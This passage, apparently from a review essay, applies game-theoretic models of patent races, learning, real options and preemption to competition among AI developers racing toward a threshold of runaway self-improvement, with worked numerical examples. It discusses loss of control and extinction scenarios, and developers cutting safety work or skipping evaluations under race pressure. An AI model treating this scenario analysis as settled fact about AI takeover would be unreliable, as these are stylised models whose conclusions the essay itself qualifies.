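A racer that gives the priors equal weight takes the step in the first decision, since a gain of 4 is better than nothing. In the second it lets the rival go ahead, since losing 11 is better than losing 12. A racer that guards against the worst case makes the opposite choices. It stands still in the first decision to avoid a loss of 5, and in the second it accepts a loss of 12 to avoid a loss of 20. Fear that the threshold is near makes it slow down when it might cross the threshold itself and speed up when its rival might.

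Players can have different worst cases. Hellmann and Thijssen model two firms deciding when to enter a market whose growth rate nobody knows. Slow growth is the worst case for a firm that no longer has to worry about its rival's timing. Fast growth can be worse for the firm that enters first, because its rival then enters sooner and ends its head start. That makes being first less valuable, so ambiguity can reduce *preemption*, which means acting early only to keep a rival from acting first. Their result concerns growth rates, so it applies to an AI threshold only by analogy, but it is a good reason to doubt that ambiguity always makes a race more frantic.

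Ambiguity about what rivals will do can have a different effect. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) cites work by Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey, who found that more of this ambiguity tends to help everyone when one player's effort discourages the other's, and to hurt everyone when it encourages the other's. Their result suggests that secrecy about plans would make matters worse if each AI developer speeds up because its rival does.

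The weakness of guarding against the worst case is that the decision depends entirely on which priors the racer includes. Adding a prior under which the threshold is certain to lie in the next unit can stop the racer at any level. Lemoine and Traeger study a milder attitude, ambiguity aversion, in which the decision-maker dislikes unreliable odds but does not consider only the worst ones. A decision-maker with this attitude will give up more to avoid crossing when the hazard is small, but may prefer to save resources for after the crossing if the hazard is large and takes a lot of resources to reduce. The effects in their climate model are modest. Possible tipping points raise the best carbon tax by up to 45 percent, and ambiguity aversion adds only a little more. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) also finds only a small increase.

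### A prize or a disaster

The arithmetic is the same whether crossing the threshold is good or bad. In many models of research races, λ is the chance of a discovery that wins the prize, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), it is the chance of a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits. The paper's starkest examples are scenarios in which AI passes an unknown level, rapidly improves itself and causes extinction.

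A rising hazard gives a racer more reason to continue if crossing the threshold brings a gain, and less if it brings a loss. Suppose the racer with the uniform prior gives up 15 for each unit of progress and wins 100 by crossing. The first unit has an expected value of only 10, so the racer should not attempt it, but at level 8 the next unit is worth 50 and the racer should sprint. If each unit instead earns 15 and crossing loses 100, the racer should take the first unit and refuse the one after level 8.

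Most racers presumably think crossing the threshold could go either way. If a controlled crossing is worth 100 and an uncontrolled one is worth −300, crossing has positive expected value when the chance of control is above 75 percent. A developer that puts this chance at 80 percent values a crossing at +20, and one that puts it at 70 percent values it at −20. Even if the two shared the same prior over the threshold and interpreted every measurement the same way, learning that the threshold was closer would make the first speed up and the second slow down.

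Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as the technology advances. The exponential prior, which gives a constant hazard, and the uniform prior both fit this assumption. But it rules out a racer that becomes more relaxed with each safe step because it increasingly doubts that there is a threshold. A model of that racer could give quite different stopping points.

The effect of speed also depends on whether crossing the threshold brings a prize or a disaster. With a hazard of 0.1 per unit of capability, a racer that covers ten units has a 63 percent chance of crossing on the way, whether it takes five months or ten. Going faster brings a prize forward and may keep it from a rival, while going slower only postpones a disaster unless the racer uses the extra time to make the crossing safer.

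Gan's model includes this benefit of delay. With his illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. He also separates the danger of each step in capability from the monthly danger of having a capable system in use. A pause ends the danger from new steps, but the monthly danger continues, falling as safety knowledge grows. Slowing down therefore lowers the total risk only if the racer learns fast enough to make up for the extra months of exposure.

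## Races in which discovery is a matter of chance

Racers also choose how fast to move, and speed costs money. Economists study this choice with models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets the exclusive right to profit from it. In the basic model, a firm's spending sets its hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding in any given month if no one has succeeded yet. Spending more raises that chance but doesn't move the firm a known distance towards the invention, so it can still lose to a firm that spends less.

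Suppose two labs each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10 percent chance of success each year. Their combined rate is 0.2, so the average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 years. If one lab doubles its rate, the combined rate rises to 0.3 and the average wait falls to about 3.3 years. The faster lab contributes two thirds of the combined rate, so it has a two in three chance of winning.

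### Paying up front or paying along the way

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm pay for its research at the start. Let h be the firm's hazard rate, a the combined hazard rate of its rivals, V the value of the prize, ρ the discount rate and x the cost. The firm can then expect

hV ÷ (a + h + ρ) − x

Without ρ, the fraction would be the firm's chance of winning multiplied by the prize. Adding ρ to the denominator reduces the prize to allow for the wait. (Loury treats the prize as a perpetual income, and V here is what that income is worth in total.)

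Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, have the firm pay x every year until somebody wins, plus a fixed cost F at the start. The firm can then expect

(hV − x) ÷ (a + h + ρ) − F

This seemingly minor change reverses the answer to whether more rivals make each firm try harder. The table shows a firm choosing between a slow programme with a hazard rate of 0.1 and a fast one with a rate of 0.2. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, F is zero and each rival has a hazard rate of 0.1.

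| Programme | Expected payoff with one rival | Expected payoff with three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 10 up front | 30.0 | 12.2 |
| Fast, 25 up front | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| Slow, 2 a year | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| Fast, 9.5 a year | 30.0 | 19.1 |

If the firm pays its costs up front, it chooses the fast programme against one rival and the slow one against three, but if it pays them annually, these choices are reversed.

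*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) explains why extra rivals lead each firm to spend less if it pays up front but more if it pays as it goes. A firm that has paid up front can't get its money back when a rival wins, so extra rivals reduce its expected prize but not its cost. If it pays as it goes, extra rivals also shorten the race on average, so spending at a faster rate costs less in total. In Loury's model, where firms pay up front, the first success still comes earlier on average when there are more firms, because their number more than makes up for the lower spending of each.

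Reinganum considers running costs more realistic, since a firm can stop work once a rival has won. AI developers have both up-front and running costs. They commit to data centres well in advance, although a loser could still use the chips for something else, so not all of that money is lost. They can cut spending on salaries and experiments when they give up. Lee and Wilde's version therefore seems closer to AI, so a new entrant would tend to make the others spend more. But a developer can stop paying only once it knows it has lost, and it might not be able to tell at first that a rival has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

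In both formulas, the loser gets nothing. Reinganum's model also allows for copying, and a larger reward for imitators makes every firm slow down. In one of her examples, copying is free and immediate, and the firms then share a simple market. Two firms would each earn 44 percent of what a single seller could, and four would each earn 16 percent. Each firm then makes less effort as the number of rivals grows, even with running costs. The firms don't stop, because a firm that waits to copy a rival may find that no rival succeeds. So if AI developers expect secrets to leak quickly, adding more developers to the race need not make it more intense.

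### Why racers spend too much

In the example with one rival, moving from the slow programme to the fast one raises the firm's expected prize from 40 to 57.1. It also lowers the rival's from 40 to 28.6, because the rival is now less likely to win. Their combined expected prize rises by only 5.7, which comes from getting the invention sooner. If the faster programme costs an extra 15 up front, the firm still gains 2.1 by switching, but the two firms together lose 9.3.

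Loury finds that each firm spends more than is socially best, because it ignores what its spending takes from its rivals. He also finds that too many firms enter, because newcomers keep arriving until they have competed away the expected profit. Lee and Wilde list both conclusions, but not among those that depend on how firms pay. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise finds that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum.

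These results might depend on the special way the models treat luck, a restriction that *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) removes. Each firm in its model chooses a probability distribution over breakthrough dates, including the chance that no breakthrough ever comes, and distributions with earlier dates cost more. The paper compares the firms' choices with that of a planner who wants the best total result and gives every firm the same distribution. By every date, each competing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be under the planner's choice. This is because a firm values winning the whole prize, while the planner values only the time saved. If one lab finds something in March that another would have found in April, the first lab collects the prize, but society only gets the discovery a month sooner.

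Some duplication is still worthwhile. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out that parallel efforts raise the chance that somebody succeeds, although competition may produce too many of them. When firms can discover different things, they can do too much research in total even if each firm does less than it should. Competition can also distort what firms work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competitors crowd into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon.

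The overspending result assumes that the winner's prize equals the discovery's value to society. Jones and Williams note that much of the theoretical literature gives reasons to expect too little private research, such as knowledge benefiting people who never paid for it. A medical discovery made with AI could be worth far more to patients than to the developer. But a developer that loses control of its AI would not pay for all the damage. The models give good reason to think that racing wastes effort, but whether total spending on AI is too high depends on the size of these benefits and harms to others.

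### When nobody can be ahead

In the basic model, a lab's hazard rate depends only on its current spending. A lab with a rate of 0.1 per year expects to wait ten years for its own success. After five years without success, it still expects to wait another ten, the same as a lab just starting at that rate. This property is called *memorylessness*. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) objects that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead.

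Reinganum's model is also memoryless, even though its firms accumulate knowledge. She assumes that the amount of knowledge a firm needs follows an exponential distribution, so a firm that has learned a lot expects to need as much more as one that has learned nothing. The exponential prior over the threshold has the same effect. A firm's best spending plan depends on the date but not on how much it or its rivals have learned, so finding out who knows more would be of no use to it. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the same holds in her 1981 work.

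The result also depends on each firm needing its own, independently drawn amount of knowledge. Suppose instead that two developers face one shared threshold and advance one unit a year, with the leader at level 50 and the follower at 45. If the leader hasn't crossed the threshold, the threshold must be above 50, so the follower can't cross it before overtaking the leader, even if the prior is exponential. If each developer's threshold were a separate exponential draw with a mean of 10, both would have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. Fudenberg and Koh use a shared threshold in their model of disaster, where only the leader's level determines whether anyone has crossed it.

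A lead also matters when experience makes discovery more likely. Fudenberg and colleagues model two firms whose hazard rates rise with the time they have spent on research. One starts slightly earlier. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if they stayed in until the end. Since both work at the same fixed pace, the early starter is the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower knows that the leader will stay in from then on, forcing the follower to quit. Continuing until then would only lose the follower money, so it drops out at once.

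The follower quits however small the leader's head start is. It might have won almost half the time, but that isn't enough if it can never become the favourite. Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similarly stark result for races in which progress involves no luck. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) describes all the firms but one in that model as quitting at the outset.

Secrecy can keep the follower in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues also study firms that choose how hard to work and see each other's efforts only after a delay. A follower can then overtake the leader before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower's chance disappears and the smallest lead is decisive again.

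### Races with stages

Followers can also stay in the race when the research has stages. In a second model from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm has to make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the final invention. A firm with less experience may get lucky, finish the first stage before its rival, and take the lead. The race therefore stays competitive for a while, and one firm may quit once the other has made the preliminary discovery.

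Grossman and Shapiro also let firms vary their effort. In their model, the race has two equally difficult stages, firms pay running costs, and each firm sees immediately when the other completes a stage. A firm increases its effort until the marginal cost of raising its hazard rate equals the gain from a breakthrough, which is the value of the position it would move to minus the value of its current position.

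The table shows solutions to the equations for a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10 percent. Maintaining a hazard rate of p costs 1 + 100p² a year, so each equal increase in speed costs more than the last.

| Position | Value of the position | Gain from next breakthrough | Hazard rate | Spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in stage one (each) | 8.8 | 35.7 | 0.18 | 4.2 |
| Leader, in stage two | 44.5 | 55.5 | 0.28 | 8.7 |
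| Follower, in stage one | 1.5 | 25.1 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| Both in stage two (each) | 26.7 | 73.3 | 0.37 | 14.4 |

When one firm finishes the first stage, it speeds up and the other slows down. The leader then has an 84 percent chance of winning. If the follower catches up, both work much harder than before. The follower is now one breakthrough away from winning 100, whereas its previous breakthrough was worth only 25.1. The former leader's position has lost 17.8 in value, so it would now gain 73.3 by winning instead of 55.5. Each firm also speeds up in response to the other.

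Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always outspends the follower and that both speed up when the follower draws level. They also prove that effort is higher when both firms are in the last stage than when both are in the first. So for competition to be most intense, the racers must be near the finish as well as level. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, report that Harris and Vickers also found competition to be most intense when firms are close together.

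It is less certain whether a firm speeds up when it first takes the lead. Being nearer the prize encourages it, but a discouraged rival puts less pressure on it. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations in which the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up in most cases and slowed down in some, while the follower always reduced its effort. Followers were most likely to quit if fixed costs were high or the prize was small. In the example above, doubling the fixed cost from 1 to 2 a year makes a firm quit as soon as it falls behind, although both firms would still enter the race.

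### Choosing how much to gamble

Firms also choose between safe and risky research. An AI developer could make many small improvements to a proven training method, or commit its computing power to a new one that will probably fail. "Risk" here means a wide spread of possible results, not danger to the public.

Whitmeyer studies this choice in contests where the best result wins the largest prize. For a broad class of costs, he finds that more unequal prizes raise the average result and make results riskier. Suppose three developers compete, and the cost of a result rises with its square root, so a result four times as good costs twice as much. If the winner takes everything and the best possible result is set at 100, the average result is 20 and the median is 6.3. If the runner-up gets a third of the same total prize, the average falls to 14.8 and the best possible result to 44.4, but the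 median rises to 11.1.

Whether more unequal prizes raise the average result depends on the costs. If a result twice as good cost twice as much, more unequal prizes would widen the spread of results but leave the average unchanged. If each further improvement cost more than the last, the average could fall. So if developers believe that the first past the threshold will take everything, we should expect them to take bigger gambles, but not necessarily to make faster progress.

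Competition might also make firms too cautious. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) finds that research in a competitive market may be too fast and involve too little risk-taking. This is consistent with Whitmeyer's result, because he compares one set of prizes with another, while the 1980 paper compares the market with what would be best for society. More unequal prizes could make firms gamble more, but still less than would be best.

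### Which race AI resembles

The memoryless race is a poor description of AI development as a whole, because developers keep their trained models, data, software tools and experienced staff, and they use one generation of AI to help build the next. A developer that has worked at the frontier for five years is better placed than one that starts today with the same budget.

A small lead does not guarantee that a developer will reach runaway self-improvement first. A follower might find a better training method before the leader does, or learn the leader's method from published work or a new employee. And if the threshold for runaway self-improvement depends on how a developer organises its research, as it does in the reproduction-number model, a follower could cross its own threshold at a lower level of capability than the leader has already reached.

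The race with stages allows for both steady accumulation and surprise, so it is probably the best of these models for AI. Its most worrying prediction is that developers have the strongest reason to spend more when they are close together near the threshold. A developer with a long lead would face less pressure, and its rivals might give up.

A weakness of Grossman and Shapiro's model is its assumption that firms always know how many stages there are and which one each firm is in. AI developers know neither. In the example, two developers in the first stage should each spend 4.2 a year. If both wrongly believed that they were both in the last stage, each would spend 14.4. If one wrongly believed that its rival had moved ahead, it would cut its own spending to 2.6, and with the higher fixed cost it would drop out while the two were still level.

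## Investing, waiting or quitting when the goal may be out of reach

In all the patent-race models described above, somebody eventually succeeds. Developers can't assume this about runaway self-improvement, because the threshold may not exist. A developer that has worked for years without reaching it has to judge whether it has been unlucky or the goal is impossible, and it can look for clues in what happens to its rivals.

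### How failure changes the odds

Suppose two labs start with even odds that a goal is feasible. If it is, each lab has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, so their joint rate is 0.4. If it isn't, neither will ever succeed. In 1,000 such races, the goal is feasible in 500. Both labs will still have failed after five years in about 68 of those, since the chance of no success in that time is e^(−2), or 0.135. They will also have failed in all 500 races where the goal is impossible. So the goal is feasible in 68 of the 568 races without a success, or about 12 percent.

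In general, if the labs start with a belief b and have a joint rate of h, then after t years without success they should believe that the goal is feasible with probability

b·e^(−ht) ÷ (b·e^(−ht) + 1 − b)

Song and Zhao use this rule for firms that see each other's results. In the example, the belief that the goal is within reach falls from 50 percent to 40 after one year, 31 after two and 23 after three. A rival's failures lower it as much as a lab's own. A lab working alone would still put the odds at 27 percent after five years.

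If the prize is worth 100 and research costs each lab 5 a year, a year's work on a feasible goal is worth about 20, so a lab should continue only while it thinks the goal is at least 25 percent likely to be feasible. Two labs reach that point and quit after 2.7 years, while a single lab quits after 5.5 years. Both cases add up to about 5.5 years of lab work, so a rival speeds up the search without changing how much is done before the labs quit.

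*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that choose how hard to work while unsure whether the goal can be reached. In the model, firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they spend less and may leave the race. Extra rivals tend to make each firm work harder at any given level of belief, but they also make that belief fall faster. At the rates above, belief would fall to 8 percent after three years with four labs, compared with 23 percent with two. Each of the four labs might therefore work harder at first than each of the two, but less hard later.

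AI developers may quit later than this, because they sell products along the way. If sales covered four fifths of their research costs, the two labs would stay in the race until their belief that the goal is feasible fell to 5 percent, which takes 7.4 years instead of 2.7. The result also depends on the hazard rate being constant if the goal is feasible. Under a uniform prior, where the hazard can rise with each safe step, a racer might have a reason to speed up even as it grew more doubtful that a threshold exists.

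### When a rival succeeds first

In the two-stage race, the follower slows down or quits when its rival completes the first stage. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that this ignores what the follower learns from the rival's success. If nobody knew whether the first stage was feasible, that success puts the follower behind but also makes the project look more promising.

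A toy calculation compares the two effects. Suppose both stages are equally difficult, only the first might be impossible, and both labs stay to the end. If the first stage is feasible, labs that are level each have an even chance of winning. Once one lab completes the first stage, the other has to finish two stages before its rival finishes one, so its chance of winning falls to one in four.

- If the follower had been 80 percent confident that the first stage was feasible, its chance of winning drops from 40 to 25 percent.
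- If three years of failure had reduced its confidence to 23 percent, its chance more than doubles, from 12 to 25 percent.

In the second case, the follower has good reason to work harder after falling behind. An announcement such as OpenAI's, that a model had reached its "High" level for self-improvement, could lead a developer to work harder if it had doubted that the level was attainable.

Choi also says the model may explain why firms shelve innovations. A leader that reveals a discovery may convince discouraged rivals that the goal is worth pursuing again.

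The encouragement matters much less if the second stage is fast. If it goes ten times as quickly as the first, the follower has less than a 5 percent chance of winning, however confident the follower now is that the goal is feasible. So a rival's success at an early milestone could well intensify an AI race, but news that a rival had crossed the self-improvement threshold might come too late to be useful.

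### When a rival may be hiding its success

In Song and Zhao's model, unlike Choi's, a firm can conceal that it has solved the first stage. If it announces the solution, it collects a reward but also lets its rival start on the second stage. Early in the race the firm announces, because the rival will probably find the solution soon anyway. Later, when the rival is close to giving up, the firm keeps quiet, because the rival would stay in the race if it heard the announcement.

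From then on, a rival's silence is weaker evidence that the first stage is impossible. If a firm hasn't succeeded, its belief that the stage is possible therefore falls more slowly, which inclines it to stay longer. But the rival may already have the solution, in which case a success would bring the firm only half the combined prizes on average. That possibility inclines the firm to leave sooner.

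In Song and Zhao's example, the firms start out 80 percent confident that the first stage is feasible, the hazard rate is 1 if it is, and the two prizes total 1.2. If research costs 0.8 per unit of time, a single firm would search for 0.693 units before quitting, while two rivals would search for a combined 0.588. The chance that anyone solves the first stage is 40 percent with one firm and 36 percent with two. If research costs 0.2, two rivals search slightly longer in total than a single firm would, which raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point from 76 percent.

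The firms quit too early when the cost of research is more than the hazard rate multiplied by half the combined prizes. For racers that expect an enormous prize from crossing the threshold, the cost is probably well below this level, so secrecy would tend to keep them in the race. The cost might be above this level for a smaller company that pays a lot for chips and capital. Two such companies could then do less research together than one would alone.

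### When a rival leaves

A racer may also see that a rival has stopped without knowing what the rival had learned. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) model two firms that each get a private signal about how promising a project is. After that, each firm sees only whether somebody has won and whether the other firm is still in the race.

Suppose each lab privately tests an idea and gets a score from 0 to 10. A lab with a score of 6 quits after six months, a lab with a score of 7 after seven, and so on. Just before six months are up, a rival that is still working could have any score from 6 to 10, with an average of 8. If it quits at six months, its score must have been 6. The remaining lab lowers its estimate of the rival's score from 8 to 6, and if it was already close to quitting, it quits at once and wishes it had done so earlier. Moscarini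 and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

The opposite problem is a "quitter's curse". A firm with a discouraging signal leaves, then sees its rival carry on because the rival's signal was much better. If the firms had shared their signals, the firm that quit might have stayed longer.

Without private information, firms with different costs would leave at different times. Leaving together suggests that each had been relying on the other's confidence. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s, which were meant to use massive parallelism. Japan's trade ministry, an American consortium, the British Alvey programme and a European programme all pursued the idea at the same time, and all gave up at the start of the 1990s. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the few machines the teams built also failed commercially, and everyone could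 see that failure whatever they had believed in private.

The model also includes firms with middling signals, which join the race if their rival joins and drop out immediately if it doesn't. Two AI developers could likewise each take the other's spending as evidence that the threshold is near, even though neither has strong evidence of its own.

The survivor's curse adds research and the quitter's curse removes it, so private information can raise or lower the total. An earlier draft, Moscarini and Squintani (2007), *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, finds too little research overall if society cares enough about getting results soon, because pessimistic firms quit too early. This is compatible with Loury's finding that racing firms spend too much, which concerns how much firms spend on a goal they know to be feasible rather than how long they persist with a doubtful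 one. Firms in a race could easily spend too fast while they are confident and give up too soon when they are not.

### What waiting is worth

A racer can also postpone a large investment until it knows more. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Building it today has an expected profit of 10. If the developer can wait a year to learn which value is right, it builds only in the good case and makes 80, for an expected profit of 40. The value of being able to wait is called *option value*, and it exists because the developer can't undo the investment.

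More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies a research project whose prize rises and falls at random. If the prize has no expected growth, a firm without rivals should invest only when the expected value of the project is at least β ÷ (β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²)

Here ρ is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the prize. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost if the volatility is 20 percent, or 3.7 times its cost if the volatility is 40 percent.

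A rival can destroy the value of waiting. In the data centre example, suppose that the first developer to build takes the whole market. Waiting is then worth less than building today if the chance of being beaten in the meantime is above 75 percent. The chance can get that high, though the threshold seems demanding, because each developer wants to build just before the other and knows that the other does too. Weeds explains that two identical firms in this position invest as soon as the project is barely profitable. The required ratio of value to cost falls from 2, or 3.7, to 1.

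In a research race, though, the first firm to invest may not be the first to succeed. Weeds finds that in such a race, either one firm invests early to get ahead and the other follows later, or both wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. They wait because each knows that if it invests, its rival will have less to gain from further delay and will soon follow, so its lead would be short. Weeds compares the waiting firms to distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end.

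So fear of a race can delay an investment as well as speed it up. AI developers have long since started investing, but this fear could still lead them all to put off a particular step, such as letting AI systems run research without human direction. If one developer takes that step, the others may quickly follow. An observer might conclude that the first developer had found evidence of a nearby threshold, as in Choi's model, when the others followed only because its move made waiting less valuable to them.

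In Weeds's model, a project's value changes whether or not anyone studies it. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai 2022), firms have to spend time investigating whether a risky, irreversible move will pay off. Whoever moves first earns more, and neither firm can see what the other has found or done. Each day without bad news makes a firm more confident in the move, but also makes it more likely that the rival has already moved. A firm without a rival would investigate until its confidence reached a fixed level, while two rivals investigate for a while and then stop at random times.

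If the rivals start out fairly optimistic, they may not investigate at all, and each instead chooses at random between making the move and giving up. This can happen even when investigating costs nothing, because a rival who investigates risks letting the other move first. A developer might skip a safety evaluation for the same reason, even if a regulator offered to pay for it.

### When everyone shares the disaster

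In Bai's model, a firm that stays out of the race loses nothing if its rival makes a mistake, but a mistake with advanced AI might harm everybody. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared risk removes the ordinary reason for caution, however large the disaster would be.

In Tan's model, two racers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss that each racer suffers if it is unsafe. The follower gets a share S of the prize and the deployer gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

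deployer: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is 50, the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, each racer loses 200 in a disaster, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The deployer's expected loss is 10, and the follower's is 40. A racer that is sure its rival is about to deploy therefore does better by deploying first, even though it expects a loss. If each racer would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the expected losses are 170 and 200. Deploying first is still better by 30, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same for both racers.

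If a disaster means a loss of 200, a racer in this position deploys for any prize above 12.5 but expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A planner who counted both racers' losses would wait until the prize reached 112.5. A larger disaster raises the prize needed for a racer to expect a net gain and the prize at which the planner would deploy, but it doesn't change the prize at which a racer deploys.

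Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race if it only made racers expect a worse catastrophe. It might even speed the race up. If a racer thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 percent, the expected loss from disaster is no longer the same whoever goes first. Going first is better by 50 when a disaster means a loss of 200, and by 130 when it means a loss of 1,000. The racers most worried about AI would have the strongest reason to hurry, and both could reason this way, since each can believe it is the more careful one.

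### Does the winner really take everything?

Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero, because the first to build such an AI would dominate its rival militarily and economically. The equations show how much the results depend on this assumption. The table uses the same numbers as before, with a disaster cost of 200.

| Follower's share of the prize | Gain from deploying first when the prize is 50 | Prizes for which racers deploy at an expected loss |
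|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 12.5 to 62.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 20.8 to 78.1 |
| 40% | −2 | 62.5 to 104.2 |
| 45% | −6 | none |

At a prize of 50, the pressure to deploy first disappears once the follower's share reaches 37.5 percent. But a small share does not shrink the dangerous range of prizes, because a deployer that keeps less of the prize needs a larger prize to profit. With a 20 percent share, the range is slightly wider than with no share. The range disappears only at a share of about 44 percent, and the worse the disaster, the closer the racers must come to an equal split. Tan therefore suggests an agreement to share the winnings, along with a financial penalty that only the deployer pays, since such a penalty would not cancel out.

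Even without such an agreement, leaked secrets, slow procurement or effective countermeasures could leave the follower with something. The follower could also benefit from safe AI as a customer. But a state that expected to lose its independence might regard second place as much worse than getting nothing, which would strengthen the pressure to deploy. Tan supports a share near zero for the follower with arguments about what such an AI could do, and nobody has yet observed a case that would test them. Such an extreme assumption is harder to defend for two companies in the same country than for two hostile states.

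A second, equally important assumption is that the racer's rival will deploy. The disaster cancels out only because the racer compares going first with going second. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan explains, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. An AI racer is in a similar position if its rival might hold back.

Suppose both racers get nothing for now if neither deploys. In the original example, deploying has an expected loss of 10, and holding back has an expected loss of 40 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. A racer should deploy if it thinks this chance is above 25 percent. If a disaster would cost 1,000, it should deploy only if the chance is above 85 percent, so the size of the disaster now matters a great deal. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if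 the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes a race before it starts, and that once a race is under way, a racer should expect its rival to press on. That may be true of some racers, but it is a claim about their beliefs, which better information could change.

The loss from a disaster also stops cancelling out if waiting makes AI safer. Tan lets safety improve with research time, but the comparison between leader and follower uses the same chance of safety for both. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy, but will do so a year later if the racer holds back, and that the extra year of research raises the chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 200, holding back has an expected loss of 20, compared with 10 for deploying now, so the racer still prefers to deploy. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, holding back has an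 expected loss of 100, compared with 170 for deploying now. The racer should then let its rival go first, because the extra year of safety research is worth more to it than the prize.

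## Cutting safety when the finish may be near: a model and its experiments

At every stage of development, a racer has to decide how much time to spend on testing and other safety work. These decisions start long before it has anything to deploy. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this repeated choice and find that the answer can reverse depending on how far away the finish line is.

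### The rules of the race

Two racers must each complete W rounds of development, choosing in each round to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c, and unsafe work avoids that cost and goes s times as fast, so a racer that always skips safety finishes after W/s rounds. In every round the racers also share an income of b from the products they sell along the way, with the faster one getting more. The first to finish wins a prize of B, which they split if they finish together.

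A racer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. One that works unsafely half the time has half that risk. In the basic version of the model, the disaster hurts only the racer that worked unsafely.

The model has three kinds of racer. One always works safely and one always works unsafely. The third, a *conditional* racer, starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 racers that meet in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more per round. Roughly, one strategy displaces another if it earns more against a rival equally likely to use either.

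In the main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and the prize is 10,000. Leaving aside the prize and the disaster, two safe racers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe racers earn 2 each. If only one racer works unsafely, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6.

### Why distance matters

B/W is the prize spread over the rounds needed to win it. The finish is near if B/W is much larger than the income b, and distant if it is much smaller.

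When the finish is near, income hardly matters. Measured in units of B/W, a safe racer gets ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe racer gets s(1 − p) against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Adding up each racer's two results shows that safety does better only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, racers keep to safety only if p, the risk of disaster, is above 78 percent. But two safe racers earn more than two unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, racers cut safety although they would all earn more if none of them did. With five racers instead of two, the upper figure rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe racer can take the prize from all the others.

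Retaliation doesn't help in a near race. A racer that works unsafely for one round gets half a round ahead. A conditional rival that copies it from then on never closes the gap, so it loses the prize as surely as a racer that stays safe throughout.

When the finish is distant, the prize and the half-round lead hardly matter. An unsafe racer can exploit a conditional racer for only one round, after which both earn the same income. An always-safe racer in the conditional racer's place would keep earning 0.6 for the whole race.

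| | Disaster risk needed, near finish | Disaster risk needed, distant finish |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe racers earn more than two unsafe ones | 33% | 50% |
| Always-safe racers outdo unsafe ones | 78% | 64% |
| Conditional racers outdo unsafe ones | 78% | 25% |

The 25 percent figure is too favourable to conditional racers. A conditional racer that meets an unsafe one works unsafely in every round but the first, yet the model's payoffs leave out its risk of disaster. Including that risk would raise the figure to 50 percent. Han and colleagues get the same 50 percent in a version where a disaster destroys the rival's earnings too. In a near race, extending the loss to the rival makes no difference, because a racer that stays safe against an unsafe rival has almost no earnings to lose.

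At a risk between 25 and 50 percent, conditional racers keep a race safe when the finish is far off, even though two unsafe racers would earn more. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range. But they measure welfare only by what the racers earn, so their advice would not apply to a disaster that also harmed everyone else.

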